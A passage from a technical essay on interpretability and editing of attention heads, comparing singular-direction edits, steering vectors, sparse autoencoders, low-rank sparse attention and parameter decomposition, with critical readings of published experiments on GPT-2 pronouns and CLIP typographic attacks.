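where τ is a constant chosen so that only the most relevant directions get a factor above 1. If τ is 0.5, for example, a direction with R = 0.7 becomes 1.2 times as strong, and one with R = 0.1 gets the minimum factor of 0.8. No direction loses more than a fifth of its strength.

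| Dataset | Unedited | Random factors | Factors based on relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 76.5 | 76.4 | 77.5 |
| Aircraft | 36.6 | 36.3 | 36.9 |
| Textures | 50.1 | 49.9 | 50.9 |

Accuracy improved on all three datasets, by at most one point, while random factors lowered it slightly. So the descriptions contain some useful information about which directions matter. But these results don't show that directions within a head need different factors. Giving every direction in a head the same factor, based on the head's average relevance, might work just as well.

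The table also gives accuracy only on the dataset each edit was made for. Basile and colleagues measured every edit on every dataset, which is how they found the link between digits and traffic signs. Doing the same here would show whether strengthening directions for flowers makes the model worse at recognising aircraft.

### Flipping a pronoun

Editing singular directions had its strongest effect in GPT-2 Small. On the gender-pronoun task, Ahmad and colleagues made the model predict "she" instead of "he", or the reverse, by changing a few directions that write pronouns.

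These directions all belong to the OV matrices of attention heads, including heads 9.7, 10.9 and 11.8. For each direction, Ahmad and colleagues replaced its coefficient z·uₖ with the average coefficient on prompts about the other gender, aₖ′. They then amplified the change by a factor s. The edit adds the sum over the chosen directions of

s σₖ (aₖ′ − z·uₖ) vₖ

to the residual stream at the last token.

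In head 9.7, for example, the direction that writes "he" has a singular value of 8.87. Its average coefficient is 0.115 on prompts about men and −0.453 on prompts about women. On a typical prompt about a man, the edit with s = 1 adds 8.87 × (−0.453 − 0.115) ≈ −5.0 along this direction, and with s = 5 it adds about −25.

The next table shows the correct pronoun's average logit minus the incorrect pronoun's, and the share of correct predictions that the edit flipped to the incorrect pronoun.

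| s | Men: lead of "he" | Men: flipped to "she" | Women: lead of "she" | Women: flipped to "he" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.53 | – | 2.84 | – |
| 1 | −1.10 | 83.5% | 1.01 | 4.7% |
| 2 | −3.82 | 100% | −1.73 | 67.0% |
| 5 | −11.80 | 100% | −9.87 | 100% |

According to the paper's main text, such edits flip the pronouns "with perfect accuracy", but for prompts about women this requires amplifying the change. At s = 1, where the edit uses coefficients that are normal for the model, it almost never turns "she" into "he".

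### What the pronoun numbers imply

The edit with s = 1 works much better in one direction than in the other, which is strange because on average it adds the same amount along each direction in both cases, only with the opposite sign. In the reported figures, the lead of the correct pronoun falls by about 2.7 for both genders when s goes from 1 to 2. Extrapolating linearly back to s = 0, where the edit should do nothing, gives a lead of about 1.6 for "he" and 3.75 for "she", but the unedited leads are 2.53 and 2.84. So something other than the pronoun directions seems to shift every prediction by about 0.9 towards "she", which may explain the difference.

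Ahmad and colleagues also edited only the masculine directions on prompts about men and only the feminine ones on prompts about women. Extending those lines back to s = 0 gives the same two values, so the shift is probably not a coincidence. It may come from a small difference in how they calculated the logits with and without the edit.

If this is right, the edit with s = 1 moves the average by about 2.7 in both cases, which brings it close to zero. The full difference between prompts about men and prompts about women is 2.53 + 2.84 = 5.37, so the chosen directions seem to carry about half of the model's information about the pronoun. That is impressive for a few directions, but it also means that giving them normal values can't completely change the concept.

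Larger values of s make up for the missing half by pushing the same directions beyond their usual range. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu proposed measuring interventions by dose, where a dose of −1 sets a direction to its value on the opposite prompt. With average coefficients, the dose here is 1 − 2s, so s = 2 gives −3 and s = 5 gives −9. The edit that flips every correct prediction for both genders therefore goes far beyond the natural difference between the two kinds of prompt.

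The effects of the separate directions are nearly additive. Each unit of s reduces the lead of "he" by 1.04 when only the masculine directions change, and the lead of "she" by 1.70 when only the feminine ones change. The sum, 2.74, is almost exactly the effect of changing all of them. This is less informative than it looks, because Ahmad and colleagues added the edit to the final residual stream, after all the heads and neurons and just before the last normalisation. If they had made the change inside head 9.7, later layers could have compensated for it or amplified it.

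Replacing coefficients with an average can also push individual predictions the wrong way. On some prompts about women, the unedited model wrongly predicted "he". The edit was meant to favour "he", but with s = 5 it changed a third of these predictions to "she". There were probably only about six such prompts, since all the percentages reported for them are multiples of a sixth. Judging by the formula, the predictions may have changed to "she" because some coefficients on these prompts were already further towards "he" than the average aₖ′. Replacing them with the average would move them back towards "she", and a large s would exaggerate this.

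The experiment is good evidence that singular directions can control a prediction. It doesn't test side effects, because the results concern only "he" and "she", and it doesn't compare editing directions with editing whole heads. To make that comparison, one could replace the entire output of the same heads with their average output on prompts about the other gender, then check which other predictions change. If this changed "he" and "she" equally well and left other predictions unchanged, separating the directions would be unnecessary.

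### Adding a vector to a head's output

One can also add a fixed vector to a head's output, instead of rescaling something the head already writes. *Inference-Time Intervention* by Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) is an early and influential example. They trained a simple classifier on each head's output to distinguish true answers from false ones, and chose the heads whose classifiers were most accurate. They then shifted the outputs of these heads in the direction associated with truth while the model generated an answer.

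This edit raised the truthfulness of Alpaca, a language model based on Llama, from 32.5 to 65.1 per cent on TruthfulQA. But Li and colleagues found a trade-off between truthfulness and helpfulness. A model can avoid falsehoods on this test by declining to give a useful answer, so an edit that is too strong can increase truthfulness while making the answers less helpful.

Adding a vector can change one concept more selectively than scaling the whole head, but it makes that change on every input. Multiplying the captioning head from the earlier example by 5 adds 12 along colour and 8 along location. Adding a vector of length 12 along colour has the same effect on colour and doesn't change location, provided the two features are perpendicular. However, the vector adds 12 along colour on every picture, including black-and-white ones, whereas scaling adds no colour when the head isn't writing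 any.

DISCO, the method of Torop and colleagues, adds vectors to the queries and values inside a head. For values, it makes the same form of edit as the older method but finds the vector differently. Torop and colleagues report that simple classifiers can separate concepts in a larger share of the query and value spaces than of the head outputs. In their tests on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, DISCO steered behaviour more effectively than several earlier methods.

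Changing the queries can control where the head attends, which adding to its output can't do. But, like an edit to the QK matrix, changing the queries can affect every concept the head reads. So a method that steers the target more effectively could still be less selective.

### Choosing both sides of an edit

Changing a singular value is a special case of a rank-one edit, which adds a matrix of the form c aᵀb to the head's OV matrix. The edited head writes an additional

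c (z·a) b.

It therefore adds b only to the extent that the input contains a. If a = u₁, b = v₁ and c = 4σ₁, this is the same as multiplying the first singular value by 5. But a and b don't have to be singular directions, and choosing other directions can remove a serious side effect.

The head in the earlier example reads "French" along a and writes p, and reads "plural" along b and writes q. On a French word that isn't plural, multiplying the head's first singular value by 5 added 2p + 2q. The rank-one edit 4aᵀp instead adds 4p, which has only a small component along q because p and q overlap slightly. On a plural word that isn't French, the edit adds nothing.

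*Steer2Edit* (2026) changes a model's weights with rank-one edits. Its disadvantage compared with SITH is that one must first find suitable read and write directions. Singular value decomposition finds candidates without any data. A rank-one edit with the wrong directions could be worse than changing a singular value, because it could make the head respond to inputs it previously ignored.

### When an edit works for the wrong reason

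An edit can have the intended effect without changing the part of the model that normally represents the concept. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes one way this can happen, which it calls an interpretability illusion.

Suppose one direction, d, is −1 on prompts about women and 1 on prompts about men, but no later layer uses it. Another direction, e, is always 0 on normal prompts, but later layers would predict "he" if it became positive. The model's actual information about gender is somewhere else. Now take the direction halfway between them,

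f = (d + e)/√2.

On a prompt about a woman, the component along f is −0.71, and on a prompt about a man it is 0.71. If we replace the first value with the second, we add 1.41 along f, which is 1 along d and 1 along e. The values along d and e change from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The change in d doesn't affect later layers, but the change in e does, so the model predicts "he".

Changing f flips the pronoun by activating a pathway that is usually inactive. In normal operation, nothing that reaches the prediction through f depends on gender. An experimenter could easily conclude that the model stores gender along f, because f differs between men and women and editing it changes the pronoun. Makelov and colleagues showed this effect in a constructed example and presented evidence that it happens in language models, both in the indirect-object task and in factual recall.

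In a published reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that the definition is too broad, because even explanations that seem correct can count as illusions under it. A direction that the model uses may also have a part that later layers ignore. They attribute the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their interventions. The example above is still valid, but the reply makes it less clear how often researchers will be misled.

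The problem is most likely when one searches for the direction with the largest effect, since the search may find a combination like f. Singular directions are less vulnerable because a head writes along vₖ with a single coefficient. If vₖ contains both d and e, changing that coefficient changes both parts together. The pathway through e is therefore active in normal operation, unless another component cancels it. This argument applies to the pronoun edit with s = 1. With s = 5, the edit could still activate something normally inactive, such as a neuron, if the edit were made before the later layers instead of after them.

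Which pathway an edit uses may not matter to someone who only wants to change the model's behaviour. But an unusual pathway makes the side effects harder to predict, because the model's normal behaviour doesn't show what else depends on that pathway. An edit's success through such a pathway also isn't evidence that the head keeps its concepts separate.

### How to compare the two units fairly

The experiments on singular directions leave the main question open because none of them measures side effects with the effect on the target held equal. Editing CLIP's unsafe directions caused less damage on safe queries than Safe-CLIP's training did, but it was also much less effective at its intended purpose, so the smaller damage may only reflect a weaker edit.

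To compare the side effects of two methods, it is better to vary the strength of each until both change the target equally than to divide each method's side effect by its effect on the target. Division would work if both effects grew in proportion to the strength of the edit. But normalisation and the neurons in later layers respond non-linearly, so a method with few side effects per unit of change in the target at low strength may have many at high strength.

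A fair test could have these steps:

1. Choose heads that carry the target and at least one unrelated concept. If a head carries only one concept, there is nothing for the smaller unit to spare.
2. Edit the same heads in each condition. In one condition, scale the whole output. In another, scale only the singular directions associated with the target.
3. As a control, scale directions from a different decomposition of the same matrix, chosen by the same procedure. If these work equally well, singular directions have no special advantage.
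4. Try several strengths, and compare the conditions where they change the target by the same amount on examples not used for choosing the directions.
5. Measure a long list of other concepts, including those the heads are known to carry, as well as the general quality of the output.

Experiments should report both the average and the largest side effect. Suppose an edit changes one concept out of a hundred by 0.5 and leaves the others alone. The root-mean-square change across the hundred concepts is only 0.05, although the damage to that one concept may be unacceptable.

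The test should also include examples with different combinations of concepts. Pictures that contain both colour and location information would show whether strengthening one also changes the other. Pictures with location but no colour would show whether a colour edit wrongly adds colour. These pictures are especially useful for comparing scaling with adding a vector, because the two methods differ most when the target concept is absent.

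In CLIP, such a test would need only modest changes to the Waterbirds experiment. One could adjust the GPT-5-mini rating at which a direction is removed until removing directions gives the same worst-group accuracy as removing heads. Because TextSpan labels some heads as dealing with colours, letters, textures and numbers, one would then ask both edited models to name colours, read letters and count objects, and see which had lost more. GPT-5-mini would also rate the whole heads, so that the comparison isn't between a language model's judgement and a person's.

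Nobody seems to have published a comparison of whole heads and singular directions that meets these conditions. Izawa and colleagues came close in one respect when they compared ways of inducing a persona at the same minimum level of coherence. But they added vectors at different places in the model, and loss of coherence is only one possible side effect.

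## Other ways to divide attention into smaller units

Singular directions must be perpendicular within a head, and each belongs to exactly one head. A model's concepts may not follow these restrictions, and other methods drop one or both of them. Sparse autoencoders learn directions from a layer's activations. Low-rank sparse attention trains a new layer of thousands of very small heads to imitate the original layer. Parameter decomposition splits the weight matrices, but chooses the pieces by how much the model's predictions depend on them.

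| Method | Learns from | Must units be perpendicular? | Can a unit span heads? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular value decomposition | Weights | Yes, within a head | No |
| Sparse autoencoder on a whole layer | Activations | No | Yes |
| Separate encoder for each head | Activations | No | It reads from one head only |
| Low-rank sparse attention | Activations | No | Yes |
| Parameter decomposition | Weights and activations | No | Yes |

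Allowing directions that aren't perpendicular can prevent the mixing in the earlier example, where strengthening one singular direction added as much "plural" as "French". The head in that example writes p for "French" and q for "plural", with a cosine of 0.1 between them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) could learn both p and q. Suppose it computes each feature's activation by taking the dot product of the head's output with p or q, subtracting 0.2, and setting negative results to zero. When the head writes p, the "French" activation is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and the "plural" activation is zero because 0.1 − 0.2 is negative. Multiplying the "French" activation by 5 then adds 4 × 0.8 = 3.2 along p, which adds "plural" only through the small part of p that lies along q.

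The disadvantage of SAEs is that their units depend on training. An SAE only approximates the activations, whereas singular value decomposition reproduces a matrix exactly. An experimenter can avoid most of the damage from this error by keeping the original activation and adding (α − 1)aₖdₖ to it. This scales feature k by α and leaves everything else unchanged, including what the SAE failed to capture, but it helps only if feature k is the right unit.

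### One encoder for a layer or one for each head

Kissane and colleagues trained each SAE on all the heads of a layer together because a feature may be a combination of several heads' outputs. They could still see which heads were responsible on a given input. Before the threshold, a feature's activation is a sum with one term per head,

w₁·z₁ + w₂·z₂ + … + w₁₂·z₁₂,

plus a constant, where zₕ is head h's part of the input and wₕ is the matching part of the encoder.

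Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, argue for encoding each head separately. They study typographic attacks, in which a written word misleads CLIP. For example, CLIP classifies a picture of a cat as a goose when the word "Goose" is written on it. They gave each head in the last fifth of CLIP's layers its own encoder, which receives only that head's output. A shared decoder then combines the features of all the heads in a layer to predict what that layer adds to the residual stream.

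They assume that heads specialise, so that one recognises the shapes of objects and another recognises written words. A feature that sums over heads could respond to both signals, activating on pictures of geese and on unrelated pictures that contain the word "goose". This mixture can't arise if each encoder takes input from only one head.

This shows only that a layer-wide encoder can mix signals from different heads. It could just as well learn two features, each relying on one head. Separate encoders prevent mixing between heads, but not within a head. Liu and colleagues write that their design ensures "true monosemanticity", but a single feature of the line-width head in Claude Haiku 3.5 could still respond to both years and split words.

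The assumption may also be wrong, since functions can be spread over several heads. In that case, summing the heads' outputs can make a concept easier to detect. Suppose four heads each write 1 when a concept is present, and each adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The sum has a signal of 4 and noise of 2, so its signal-to-noise ratio is twice that of any one head. Separate encoders would each have to detect the weaker signal of a single head, and an experimenter would have to find and edit four features instead of one.

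### What the separate encoders achieved

Liu and colleagues compared their design with a layer-wide encoder of the same size. To find the heads that respond to text, they ranked heads by two scores. For the text attribution score, they added a word at the edge of a picture and measured how much a feature's activation depended on the part with the word. The clarity score is the average similarity between the pictures that activate a feature. Text features tend to have low clarity because they activate on pictures that have little in common except writing. For the comparison, they counted each feature of the layer-wide encoder towards the head that contributed most to it.

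The next table shows how well each ranking agreed with the heads' actual importance, which is how much accuracy under attack recovered when each head was suppressed on its own. A value of 1 means perfect agreement.

| Ranking | CLIP version | Separate encoders | Layer-wide encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text attribution | ViT-B/16 | 0.569 | 0.576 |
| Text attribution | ViT-H/14 | 0.350 | 0.340 |
| Clarity | ViT-B/16 | 0.712 | 0.494 |
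| Clarity | ViT-H/14 | 0.404 | 0.116 |

Separate encoders were much better for the clarity score and made no real difference to text attribution. The clarity figures for separate encoders come from 50,000 pictures, and it isn't clear whether the layer-wide figures do too. But separate encoders still reached 0.553 and 0.374 with only 1,000 pictures, so the number of pictures probably doesn't explain the advantage. A simpler ranking that used gradients without learned features got 0.654 and 0.403, better than text attribution with either kind of encoder.

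The separate encoders reproduced the layer's output with errors 17 to 23 per cent larger than the layer-wide encoder's. The layer-wide encoder's features were spread widely over the heads, with the main head's share of a feature only 0.10 to 0.14, when an even spread would give 0.06 to 0.08. Liu and colleagues see this as unwanted mixing, but we would also expect it if CLIP's concepts really are spread over many heads. The layer-wide encoder's lower error doesn't show which explanation is right, because an encoder that can read from every head has more freedom and should do better in either case.

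They edited whole heads in the intervention itself. CLIP summarises a picture at a special position called the class token. In the selected heads, they made the class token attend only to itself, so it received nothing from the picture. When they chose heads by clarity, average accuracy over five versions of CLIP rose from 45.6 to 82.4 per cent on photographs of objects with misleading sticky notes and fell from 81.5 to 80.5 per cent on ordinary pictures. Suppressing the same number of randomly chosen heads lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by 3.9 to 11.6 points, depending on the version.

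The largest version lost 3.3 points, which the average does not show. Liu and colleagues reduced this loss to 0.4 points by suppressing a head only when its output was unusually large compared with its output on pictures without text. This rule also lowered average accuracy on the sticky-note photographs from 82.4 to 76.8 per cent. Editing a head only when it seems to be performing the unwanted function is a sensible way to limit side effects without dividing the head, although a large output could also come from another function.

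Liu and colleagues didn't measure how much worse CLIP becomes at reading, the most obvious ability to lose. Some of the heads may also do more than respond to text. In ViT-B/16, text attribution ranked the heads almost as well when a blank or solid border replaced the added word. The researchers conclude that some of these heads respond to borders in general. They didn't edit individual features, so it is unknown whether doing so would have preserved these other functions.

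### Low-rank sparse attention

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, replace the heads themselves. For each 12-head layer of Pythia-160M, they trained about 6,000 small heads to predict the layer's output from its input. Each small head reads one direction r and writes one direction w. At position i it writes zᵢw, where

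zᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ (xⱼ·r).

Only the 64 small heads with the largest zᵢ contribute at each position. For Llama 3.1 8B, there were about 32,000 small heads per layer, with 128 active at a time.

A small head resembles a singular direction of an OV matrix, but its attention pattern doesn't have to match any original head's. When He and colleagues kept the original QK matrices for routing, the new layer left 12.4 per cent of the variance in the output unexplained, compared with 11.3 per cent when it learned its own routing. So the learned routing differs somewhat from the original, but the original works nearly as well.

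They wanted to simplify the routing as much as the content, but accuracy dropped sharply when the QK matrices had fewer dimensions than in the original heads. Giving each of 6,000 small heads its own full-sized QK matrix would take too many parameters, so in Pythia-160M, each group of 64 heads shares one. An experimenter can therefore change what one small head writes without affecting the others, but changing where it attends also changes where the rest of its group attends.

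Jermyn and colleagues had a similar difficulty when they tried to rebuild attention patterns from pairs of directions, one for the query and one for the key. They couldn't match the original patterns well with a reasonable number of active pairs. Around a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, however many others they allowed. They suspect that single directions are not enough. They had also tried a replacement layer with many heads, but set it aside because it was hard to train. Both efforts suggest that dividing what a head writes is easier than dividing where it attends.

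Many of the small heads draw on more than one original head. One that predicts "you" by induction draws about equally on heads 5.0 and 5.7 of Pythia-160M. To measure how common this is, He and colleagues counted how many original heads it takes to account for 90 per cent of each small head's output. About half of the small heads needed one, a quarter needed two, and the rest needed three or more. (Elsewhere they write that only about 25 per cent are spread over several heads, which doesn't fit this breakdown.) This is weaker evidence for units that cross heads than the experiment in which Jermyn and colleagues forbade crossing and needed more features. He and colleagues allowed crossing, so the small heads may have used several original heads without needing to.

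The small heads are about as interpretable as SAE features. A language model wrote a description of each unit and then tried to predict its activity from the description. In 24 comparisons (two kinds of activity in each of 12 layers), the small heads scored higher in 6 and lower in 3, with no significant difference in the other 15.

The units can have narrow functions. On the prompt "36+62=", for example, three small heads in Llama 3.1 8B copy information about the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so 36 is the only number that all three respond to.

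Manipulating even a narrow unit can have side effects. One small head in layer 15 responds when the second number in an addition ends in 2. It also responds to multiplication by 2 or 12, division by 2, and subtractions in which the smaller number ends in 2. Removing it to change addition would probably affect the other operations. He and colleagues removed small heads to find out which ones a task depends on, but didn't report testing steering or effects on other tasks.

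### Parameter decomposition

Braun and colleagues proposed attribution-based parameter decomposition in January 2025, and Bushnaq and colleagues proposed a more scalable version, stochastic parameter decomposition, in June. Both methods write a network's weights as a sum of simple parts, only a few of which matter on any one input. In the later version, each part belongs to one weight matrix and has one read direction and one write direction, which takes much less memory than making each part as large as the whole network.

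Unlike singular directions, the parts need not be perpendicular, and there can be more of them than the matrix has dimensions. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* applies a further version of the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Training works roughly as follows:

1. A second network estimates the importance g of each part at each position in the text, from 0 for unnecessary to 1 for essential.
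2. The method multiplies each part by a number between g and 1. A part with g = 1 stays as it is, while a part with g = 0 can be weakened by any amount.
3. Training rewards parts and estimates of importance that leave the model's predictions unchanged, both for random choices of these numbers and for choices designed to do as much damage as possible.
4. Penalties favour low values of g and parts that matter on few inputs.

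The unnecessary parts must be removable in any combination, not just all together. If two parts cancel each other out, removing only one changes the predictions, so the method has to count both as important. It can therefore reveal side effects that the cancellation would otherwise hide.

A single read direction can still serve two functions. In some decompositions, a part contributed to one computation when its input was strongly positive and to an unrelated one when its input was strongly negative. The penalty on parts that matter often should favor splitting such a part in two. The two ends of a singular direction can also serve different functions.

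In an attention layer, a part of the query matrix and a part of the key matrix work as a pair. Leaving aside the effect of position, the pair adds

sₕ (xᵢ·q)(xⱼ·k)

to the score in head h. Here q and k are the directions that the two parts read from, and sₕ is the strength of the pair in that head. So one pair can influence the routing of several heads at once.

One such pair makes tokens attend to recent tokens. Its weights are largest in the layer's clearest previous-token head but also substantial in others. Removing its query part reduced attention to recent tokens much more than removing any other query part. When the researchers subtracted the pair's contribution from the scores, attention to recent tokens disappeared in every head that had attended strongly to them. This result is much better evidence of a function that spans heads than the size of the weights alone.

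However, this pair is not a promising target for editing, because both parts matter on more than 96 per cent of tokens, so removing them would affect almost everything the layer does. Even a cleanly identified part can have very broad effects if the model uses it all the time.

The decomposition is also far from exact. Keeping only the parts with some estimated importance raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12 per cent of its training. Predictions changed drastically when the search for harmful combinations of "unnecessary" parts ran for 160 steps instead of 20, so some parts that seem irrelevant on an input can still matter.

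### Features that split or fail to activate

A common objection to SAEs is that their features depend on dictionary size. A larger dictionary can reconstruct activations better by replacing one general feature with several narrow ones. For example, a small dictionary may have a single "surname" feature, while a larger one may have separate features for French surnames, surnames in sport and surnames in bylines. Scaling one of these narrower features would no longer change how the model handles surnames in general.

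Parameter decomposition seems to avoid this splitting. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* made the number of available parts eight times larger, but the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. In transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input, the number of features in use grew almost in proportion to the dictionary. The difference plausibly arises because the random multipliers would often switch on a redundant narrow part when the model didn't need it, which would spoil the predictions. But these transcoders replaced layers of neurons, so the comparison doesn't show how much features split in SAEs on attention layers.

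Features may also change from one training run to the next. Liu and colleagues trained their encoders three times on ViT-B/16, and the resulting rankings of heads by clarity correlated at 0.989 or higher. This is reassuring for choosing heads, but it doesn't show that the individual features were the same, because each head's score is an average over many features. The choice of heads was less stable on the image encoder of InternVL3.5, a larger model that answers questions about pictures. In the deepest of the layers concerned, only a quarter of the heads selected in either of two runs were selected in both. Suppressing the selected heads had no effect on that model's accuracy.

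A feature may also stay inactive on text where its description suggests it should activate. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for surnames and another for "Smith", and the "Smith" direction already encodes that it is a surname. The SAE can then reconstruct "Smith" with one active feature instead of two, so the penalty on active features encourages it to leave the surname feature off. Researchers call this feature absorption. Removing the surname feature would remove the surname information from most surnames but not from "Smith", and a test on a few other names would not reveal this.

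One remedy is to train several dictionaries of increasing size, each containing the previous one, and require each to reconstruct the activations by itself. The smallest has too few features to include one for "Smith", so it has to keep a general surname feature. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda proposed these "Matryoshka" SAEs in 2024.

Sometimes a feature is inactive where we expect it to activate because our description of it is wrong. Kissane and colleagues studied a feature that predicts "board" by induction, for instance after a second "black" in a text that has already mentioned a blackboard. In a million tokens, they found 68 places where the text fitted this pattern but the feature was inactive. When they checked, "board" wasn't a sensible prediction in any of them, often because the context gave a stronger reason to expect another token. So we can't count missing activations as errors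 without looking at the examples.

Both SAEs and low-rank sparse attention leave part of a layer unexplained. He and colleagues found that the two methods tend to make large errors on the same tokens and in similar directions, so switching from one to the other may not help with a concept that the first one misses.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

Interpretable units are not necessarily good for control. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) built *AxBench*, a benchmark for steering models and detecting concepts, and tested methods on two sizes of Gemma 2. Asking for the concept in the prompt steered the models best, followed by fine-tuning. SAEs were not competitive at either task. Even the difference between average activations with and without the concept was better than SAEs at detection.

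Part of the problem may be how experimenters choose features. *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes features that respond to a concept in the input from features that promote it in the output, and finds that few do both well. Leaving out features with little effect on the output made steering two to three times as effective, which brought SAEs close to the performance of methods that learn from labelled examples. Experimenters usually label a feature by the text that activates it, so they may select the wrong features for an edit.

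Neither result is specific to attention heads, and prompting isn't always a substitute for editing. You can prompt a model to mention colours more often, but prompting can't remove its ability to represent colour.

The researchers also edited the four-layer model they had decomposed and measured the side effects. They wanted the model to complete every emoticon as a surprised face, with "o" after ":", without changing its predictions after ordinary colons. They found a part that matters almost only at the start of emoticons and changed its write direction to one that promotes "o". For comparison, they trained a LoRA adapter, a small correction to the same weight matrix, to produce "o" in the same places and leave other predictions unchanged.

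They varied the strength of both methods and compared how much each changed other predictions when both gave "o" the same probability. This kind of comparison is missing for singular directions. An adapter trained on 947 examples had smaller side effects than the edit, both on the 20 tokens on either side of the emoticon and on other text. An adapter trained on only 10 examples had smaller side effects than the edit on the neighbouring tokens but larger ones on other text.

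The edit needed no training examples beyond those used for the decomposition, and someone can inspect exactly what it changed. The adapter also depended on the decomposition, because its training examples were places where the chosen part was important. But the researchers picked the behaviour because the model seemed to handle it with only a few specialised parts, and simple training still did better when it had enough examples. They made the edit in a layer of neurons, so the experiment doesn't show how well parameter decomposition would separate the functions of a polysemantic attention head.
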